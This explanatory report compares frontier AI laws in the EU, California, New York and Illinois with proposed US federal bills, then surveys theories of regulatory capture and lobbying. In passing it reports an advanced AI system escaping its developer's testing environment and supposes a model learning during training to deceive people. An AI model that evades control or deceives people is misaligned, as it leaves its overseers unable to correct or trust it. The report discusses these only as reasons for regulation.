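# Unintended Consequences of Regulating Large Frontier AI Developers: Regulatory Capture and Path Dependence

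## What it means to regulate a few large AI developers

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to frontier developers, the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. There are only a handful of them, because such a model takes more money, specialised chips and engineers than most firms can assemble. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all had statutes aimed at this group. A firm that builds an app on another company's model, or trains a modest model of its own, mostly falls outside these laws.

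Regulating a few large AI developers differs from regulating an industry with many firms, such as restaurants. Enforcement officials deal with the same companies repeatedly, and those companies usually know the technology better than the officials do. A single number in a definition can determine whether the law covers a company. Lawmakers also borrow wording from one another, so an early choice can spread before anyone knows how well it works. Any of this can have effects that lawmakers didn't intend.

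### Three kinds of regulatory trigger

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings a company under a rule. In AI law, the trigger can be a property of the model, a property of the company, or how the AI is used.

Model-based regulation usually relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Current laws set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers train on many thousands of chips at once. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced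 ones.

Use-based regulation targets what people do with an AI system. The same EU Act regulates "high-risk" uses this way, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. A program that ranks job applicants is covered whatever the size of its underlying model. These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. Some critics of frontier regulation want more emphasis on the use-based approach. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot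 manage the risk alone.

Under entity-based regulation, whether a rule applies depends on the company. California's main test of this type is annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company still meets it.

The three US states combine a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. A developer falls under the law only if it trains a model with enough compute, and the heavier duties apply only if it also has enough revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has some duties in California but not the main ones. A company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under the California law, although the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk.

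### The European Union's duties

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its top tier covers general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots) with systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act, as adopted, requires the provider of such a model to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
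- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion

A code of practice narrows the meaning of systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation lists the code's categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Article 101, as adopted, allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The supervisor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the July 2026 amendment enlarged the office's role, making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The amendment seems to have left the duties on the models themselves unchanged. The most direct statement of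 this is in Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, a weak source because it is a web page with no named author. It dates the model duties from August 2, 2025 and the penalties from August 2, 2026.

### Three state laws on one template

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to keep developers accountable. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than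 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A frontier model must materially contribute to a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

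A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks, secures its unreleased models and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger.

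Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (within 24 hours if life is in immediate danger), avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

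Each company writes its own framework. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a company that promises more takes on more legal exposure than one that promises little. John Bailey defends the general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

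New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it was not specific enough, then signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's compute and revenue figures and its list of framework topics. Compared with California's law, it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports (72 hours) and a higher maximum fine ($3 million for repeat violations), and it has no whistleblower section.

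New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the large developers pay for it in proportional shares. Each must file a disclosure statement naming its major owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement is a registration rather than a licence, because the law sets no test that the model has to pass. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a general power that California's statute does not give its emergency office.

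The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. It keeps the same trigger and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to Dunne (2026). The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists whistleblower duties and a bar on local AI rules among the law's other distinctive features, but California's statute already has versions of both.

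Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the signed Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be much higher, at $600 million.

None of the four laws names a company. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* identifies Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms under the Illinois law. California and New York use the same trigger, so a firm that meets it in Illinois meets it in those states too. The Center for Data Innovation notes that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, so xAI also meets the compute test. Better information should come in 2027, when New York's office has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed.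 The state laws attach most duties to particular models, so even a listed company needs no transparency report for a model that took less than 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Highest penalty | Companies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier (duties since August 2025) | Model above 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of models above the line; Grok 3 exceeds it |
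| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Anthropic, OpenAI and others that meet both tests |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | As California, but incident reports in 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years; share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
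| Illinois Act (from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same as California | As California, but incident reports in 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement and fee; yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same group |

So only the EU and California rules are binding as of December 2026, and no company has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois requirement, which leaves little evidence about how these laws work. Dunne thinks the three state laws look deliberately coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office to California's transparency rules and Illinois adding the audit. Their combined reach may be large. Lawmakers told Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. That estimate comes from people promoting the law, but the practical reach could well be wider,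 since a framework that a developer publishes for California is available to people everywhere.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The texts of the statutes don't show whether lawmakers sensibly wrote good practice into law and extended it to developers that lagged behind, or whether the companies wrote the standard and the states simply enacted it.

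### Unintended consequences, capture and path dependence

An unintended consequence of a rule is an effect that its makers did not aim for. Effects they foresaw and accepted are worth treating separately, because somebody has at least weighed them. Members of a legislature may expect different things from a statute, so the written findings at its start are often the best evidence of what the legislature as a whole expected.

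California's findings are unusually open about the gap in coverage. They refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also state that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case the state may need further legislation. The gap was therefore foreseen and accepted. The findings do not mention the possibility that the law itself could push risky work towards smaller firms, because customers or engineers moved there to avoid its requirements. That shift would be an unintended consequence in the full sense.

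Others may have worked for an effect that legislators did not want. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence. Influence alone does not meet this definition, because a company may lobby for a rule that serves the public well. Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later alternatives harder or more expensive to adopt, so that the order of events shapes the outcome. It can occur without lobbying when officials, auditors and companies have built their routines around the first version of a rule.

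Rules for a few large developers could lead to results that lawmakers did not want through five mechanisms. The first is influence, where the regulated companies shape the rules or their enforcement to suit themselves. The second is cost, where compliance may burden rivals more than the firms that lawmakers had in mind. The third is displacement, where risky activity moves to developers, places or kinds of model outside the rules. The fourth is lock-in, where a definition or an institution stays in place after a better one is available because switching has become too difficult. The fifth is informal state power, which grows when a government that deals with only a few companies can get its way by pressuring them, without legal authority for its demands.

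## Why lawmakers single out the largest developers

The EU and three US states have put duties on frontier AI developers, a few very rich companies, while several bills that covered thousands of businesses have failed or been scaled back. This is not what one of the best-known theories of lobbying predicts. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little, so frontier developers should be among the hardest companies to regulate.

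### Olson's condition

Let B be the value of a policy to a whole group, s the share of that value that goes to one member, and c the cost of lobbying for the policy. The member will pay for the lobbying alone, even if nobody else contributes, when

sB > c

Suppose a rule change would give four frontier developers $100 million each and cost 40 million people $10 each, so that both sides have $400 million at stake. If a lobbying campaign costs $20 million, any one of the developers could pay for all of it and still come out $80 million ahead. The public could fund an equally large opposing campaign for 50 cents a person, but each person would benefit from its success even without contributing, and most people value the hour it would take to write to a legislator at more than the $10 they stand to lose.

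A bigger public loss barely changes this. If the policy cost each person $100, the public would lose $4 billion, ten times what the firms gain, but one person's stake would still be tiny next to $20 million. Uncertainty about success matters more to the firms. If the campaign works with probability p, the condition becomes psB > c, so a firm in this example would lobby alone only if it thought the campaign had more than a 20% chance of working.

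Olson's condition also applies when firms want to stop a rule, with B as the compliance cost they avoid. This suggests that frontier developers would block or weaken rules aimed at them, but the condition concerns who will pay for lobbying, not who will win. It also assumes that group members want the same thing, and frontier developers are competitors.

### What can reverse the prediction

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He called cases like Olson's example, in which a few benefit and many bear the costs, client politics. He called the reverse, in which a few bear the costs and many benefit, entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought that such laws pass when someone takes up the cause and wins the public's attention, often after a scandal or a disaster. A standard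 example is the US car safety law of 1966, which followed Ralph Nader's attacks on the car industry. Olson's condition doesn't stop an entrepreneur like Nader, who is rewarded with something other than a $10 share of the benefit, such as votes, reputation or the satisfaction of winning.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, and advocacy groups with a few committed donors worked on them. There have also been alarming incidents. When six members of the US House introduced a federal bill in July 2026, one of them, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office.

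A law that covers only the largest developers also faces fewer opponents. Unlike Olson's large, unorganised groups, many small businesses already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations, which they joined for other reasons. Olson recognised that such organisations can lobby as a by-product of the services they sell to members. A rule for every business that uses AI would give these organisations a reason to lobby against it.

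Efficiency is another argument for exemptions. The economists William Brock and David Evans, who studied tiered regulation in the 1980s, showed that lighter rules for small firms can make sense when compliance and enforcement have fixed costs. Suppose a rule costs every firm $500,000 and supervising each firm costs the government another $100,000. Covering five frontier developers costs $3 million. Adding 2,000 smaller firms costs another $1.2 billion but reduces risk very little if the five account for nearly all of it. The exemption also keeps 2,000 firms from complaining to their legislators. In California, which has 80 Assembly districts, that would be an average of 25 firms per district.

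Supervision takes expertise that governments lack. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect technically competent regulators to remain scarce even if money is plentiful. They put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten, and they want the government to focus its regulators on the few firms where oversight matters most.

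Large firms may also decide that a light rule isn't worth fighting. If a developer already publishes a safety framework, as the major ones did before SB 53, a law that requires one might cost it an extra $2 million, and spending $20 million to fight it would make no sense. A firm may even benefit if the law also replaces several different state rules with a single national one.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the Texas bill

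California's SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Critics warned that the bill would cover more and more models as computing costs fell, and a later amendment limited it to models that also had at least $100 million in computing costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the final version would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's failure to do so caused such a harm.

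The frontier developers were divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were in favour, and Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng were against.

Small companies also opposed the bill, despite the exemption. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter against it from founders, hardly any of whom could have afforded a training run large enough to be covered. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters a large developer has published for anyone to use, and they feared that the bill's liability would make firms like Meta stop publishing them. A narrow rule can therefore face broad opposition if enough companies depend on the firms it covers.

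Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which targets much the same companies but replaces the duty of care with a duty to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic and the advocacy group Encode endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead, and trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Comparing the two bills suggests that the severity of the duties decided the outcome, despite the reason given in the veto message. But other things had also changed in that year. Newsom had commissioned a report from a group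 of experts that included Li, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations on transparency.

A Texas bill was much broader. HB 1709, by the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have applied to any system whose decisions had a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare, or to opportunities such as a job.

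Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that posting a job advertisement on social media could have required an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees it. Their example is a small business, which seems to be a mistake, since they also say the bill exempted small businesses. But their argument still applies to a regional bank or a hospital group. Ball was not a neutral observer, as he had publicly criticised the bill while it was pending.

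In March 2025, Capriglione replaced HB 1709 with HB 149, which dropped the assessments for private companies and mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI. Free-market groups and technology trade associations had attacked the original bill. Supporters of similar bills elsewhere, often consumer and civil rights groups, wanted protection against discrimination by algorithms. HB 1709 failed even though it exempted small businesses, which suggests that opposition from mid-sized and large users of AI was enough to defeat it. Similar bills appeared in at least a dozen states. Colorado enacted one in 2024, then postponed its effective date, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025.

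The EU's experience supports the same conclusion. Its July 2026 postponement gave relief to the many businesses with high-risk uses of AI, but apparently not to the developers of the largest models.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has argued as much about whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption, as about the companies. Many in the industry wanted preemption to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A few rich companies backed the effort, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

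On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have put transparency duties and audits on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and, in exchange, barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft, without explaining how that differs from preemption.

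The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister thought the draft might get around the obstacles that had stopped earlier technology bills, because it left out most businesses that merely use AI and limited its preemption. That analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). It was right about one source of trouble, as ordinary businesses were not prominent among the critics. But plenty of others were:

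- NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.
- The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.
- The Tech Oversight Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation both complained that it turned a floor for state law into a federal ceiling.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter".

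Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a critic of the bill, backed its independent audits but wanted states to keep the lead, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In the same article, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Branch's objection is a problem for the argument from scarce expertise, because supervising a short list of companies takes fewer staff but still requires some.

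Seven weeks later, on July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with the duties of the tier below plus some of its own:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
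| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time once the order is final. It narrows the preemption to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the preemption targets the three existing state laws.

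Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, promoted the bill as covering a "handful of companies" and sparing start-ups. This is true of the two upper tiers. The lowest tier has no revenue test, whereas the June draft exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. So a start-up that managed to pay for a large enough training run would have duties under the July bill that it wouldn't have had under the June draft.

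*What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements of her bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for leaving the rest of the industry alone. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A sponsor's collection naturally leaves out opponents, and some of the supporters work on independent verification, which the bill would make compulsory. NetChoice's June complaint about audits seems to apply to the July bill too.

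OpenAI publicly backed parts of the bill on September 15. It had supported state AI legislation before, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating something stronger. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws. A duty of care had been central to SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Two years later OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. This doesn't show that OpenAI supported every clause, but preemption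 may well have made the rest easier to accept. Preemption also mattered a lot to free-market groups. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of this. The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote, since 11 AI bills cleared committee that summer and none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January 2027, when all unfinished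 bills lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Sponsors may well do so, since the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, but the new majority will have to settle the same argument over preemption.

### The case on the merits

Even if all of this is true, the largest developers could still be the right target. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case that they are. Ball, a policy researcher, co-wrote the paper shortly before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They favour entity-based regulation because they think the risk comes from everything a company does, not just from the properties of each model.

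Suppose a developer guards a powerful training method badly and a foreign government steals it. That government can now build a dangerous model of its own, although the developer's models have not changed. Or suppose a company has one model that is a very capable autonomous agent but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does have such knowledge. Someone who combined the two could do more harm than with either alone, but an inspector who checked each model separately might pass both. Poor staff vetting could also let an insider sabotage the systems that a company uses to keep its models safe.

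Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. US regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Approving drugs one at a time makes sense because what a manufacturer does later usually doesn't make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because it needs continuous monitoring for new attacks and its developer keeps changing it.

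Lawmakers think regulating users would miss much of the danger. If a model learns to deceive people, it does so during training, and users, who might be the ones deceived, have little chance of noticing.

Nobody knows how large the risks of frontier AI are, and supporters of regulating by company size see finding out as perhaps the main job of regulation for now. Frontier companies are the first to see new capabilities. A law that applied only once a model had shown dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A law based on company size avoids this because the company has the same duties whatever its tests find.

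Their sample trigger is $1 billion in spending on general-purpose AI research and development, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. That is far more than an ordinary start-up spends. They also expect the list of big spenders to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise this trigger less often than one tied to models. A later section covers the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

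The choice of financial measure affects which duties apply to a developer. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and earns $100 million a year would not be subject to California's main duties, because its revenue is too low. It would be in the FRONTIER Act's large tier if it had trained a big enough model, because over 36 months it would have spent $4.5 billion and earned $300 million. With no product and no revenue, it would drop to the bill's lowest tier and have to provide only transparency and incident reports, but it would still be covered under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. If risk depends on what a company builds, spending looks like the better measure, because a laboratory can develop a very powerful model before it sells anything.

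A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need special rules if dangerous models from smaller firms became common, but they admit that they don't have a good answer for the smaller firms.

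The argument about banks and stolen secrets is persuasive on why a regulator should look at the whole company, but weaker on why it should single out big companies, since a small laboratory can also have careless security or a disloyal employee. The argument still needs the premise that the biggest spenders build the most capable systems. That has mostly been true, but the paper contains no data on how risk varies with spending and presents the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

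### Political convenience or real differences in risk

Sponsors' statements don't help much in telling the two explanations apart. Franklin cited both the power of the models and the relief for start-ups. The fate of the bills is more informative, particularly if the comparison includes a statute Utah enacted in 2024. It requires many businesses to tell people in certain situations that they are dealing with generative AI, which places a very small burden on each business.

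| | Few large developers | Many businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Texas HB 1709 (replaced), Colorado's 2024 law (enacted, then postponed) |
| Lighter duties | California SB 53 (enacted) | Utah's disclosure law (enacted) |

In this small sample, the weight of a bill's duties predicts whether it became law better than the number of companies it covered. SB 1047 failed even though it applied to only the largest developers, while Utah passed a law with a much broader reach. Covering fewer companies may still help a bill pass when its duties are moderate. Illinois passed a yearly independent audit requirement for the largest developers, and it is hard to imagine a legislature imposing that on every business with a chatbot. But these are a few bills from different states, dealing with different harms, and a different selection might not show the same pattern.

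U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and the stated aim is to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If training became so cheap that a small firm could build a dangerous model below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. Sponsors who cared only about risk would presumably have allowed changes in both directions. One likely motive for the restriction is to reassure smaller companies, though a general reluctance to let an agency expand its own reach would explain it equally well.

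A measure of risk that doesn't depend on a company's size would settle whether the danger is concentrated at leading developers, and no good one exists. The incident Houchin cited happened at a leading developer, which fits the view that it is. But leading developers also run more safety tests than most and publish more of the results, so part of the apparent difference could come from how little anyone knows about the rest.

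## How regulated firms can gain control of their rules

Economists and political scientists studied how railway, trucking, airline and banking firms influence their own regulation long before anyone applied this research to AI. They disagree about how much control firms usually gain and whether gaining it requires anyone to behave badly.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a good that industries buy from political parties. Industries can profit if the state uses its power of coercion on their behalf, and parties need votes and resources such as campaign money and volunteers.

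An industry can ask the government for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, or price-fixing. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have valued $2.5 billion in cash as highly as the quota, but would have had to share it with every new refinery.

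Voters put up with such policies partly because, as Olson argued, each person's loss is too small to be worth fighting over. Stigler added that people vote only once every few years, on hundreds of issues together, so they have little reason to learn about oil quotas. In his account, a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect someone else, and can't build a majority out of people who mildly dislike each favour.

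Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, so the railways had the most to gain from strict limits in states where rail journeys were short. Limits were stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

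Stigler admitted that his other test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws and when, gave much weaker results. A fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article is also less about giant companies than its reputation suggests. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%. The exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern quite well.

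### Why capture is usually partial

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, gave the theory a mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a regulator sets the price p in an industry to maximise political support, M:

M = M(p, π)

Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with the industry's profit π, because firms reward the regulator. Profit itself depends on the price. At the price that maximises support, a small increase would win exactly as much support from firms as it would lose from consumers:

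(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The right-hand side is positive because ∂M/∂p is negative. So dπ/dp must also be positive, and profit would still grow if the price rose. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak and dπ/dp is zero, so the regulator sets a price below that level. The price will still be above the competitive level as long as a small increase from that level wins more support through higher profit than it loses through the higher price.

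Suppose a product costs $20 to make and consumers buy 100 − p units at price p. Competition would push the price down to $20, while a monopolist would charge $60 and make $1,600. Let each dollar of industry profit add one unit of political support for the regulator and each dollar on the price subtract 40, so that total support is M = π − 40p, where π is profit. The regulator maximises its support by setting the price at $40, which gives the industry $1,200. If consumers organise and each dollar on the price subtracts 60 units instead, the regulator's best price falls to $30 and the industry's profit to $700. The industry gets the full monopoly price only if consumers have no political weight.

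Peltzman's model predicts partial capture. Firms are usually better off than under competition, but they rarely get everything they want, because the last few dollars of profit are worth little to them and still annoy consumers. Peltzman also expected regulation to help firms most in industries that would otherwise be very competitive, and to help consumers most in industries that would otherwise be monopolies.

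The same reasoning applies if p is the risk that a safety rule lets companies impose on the public. It predicts a rule stricter than the companies would like but weaker than a well-informed public would choose. However, people notice prices more easily than risks, so the public's preferences may have little influence on the rule until an accident makes the risk visible.

Peltzman later added that a rule can do good overall and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, whose costs established companies can bear more easily than small innovators can. An advantage for large firms therefore doesn't show that a safety law is bad.

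### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave a role to people who support a rule because they think it is right, a group Stigler and Peltzman had said little about. Yandle had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised that companies sometimes defended the costly rules he wanted to remove.

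His explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers quietly provide money. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other.

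Yandle's later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want a ban on Sunday sales but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, which would hurt them too. Details also mattered in a 1977 US clean air law, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the requirement took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it.

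The moral argument for a rule can be sound even when a bootlegger benefits. Lumber prices rose in the early 1990s after courts and agencies protected the habitat of the northern spotted owl. The restrictions put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits, but only 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser, whose quarterly earnings rose 81% from a year earlier. Those earnings are not evidence for or against the need to protect the owl.

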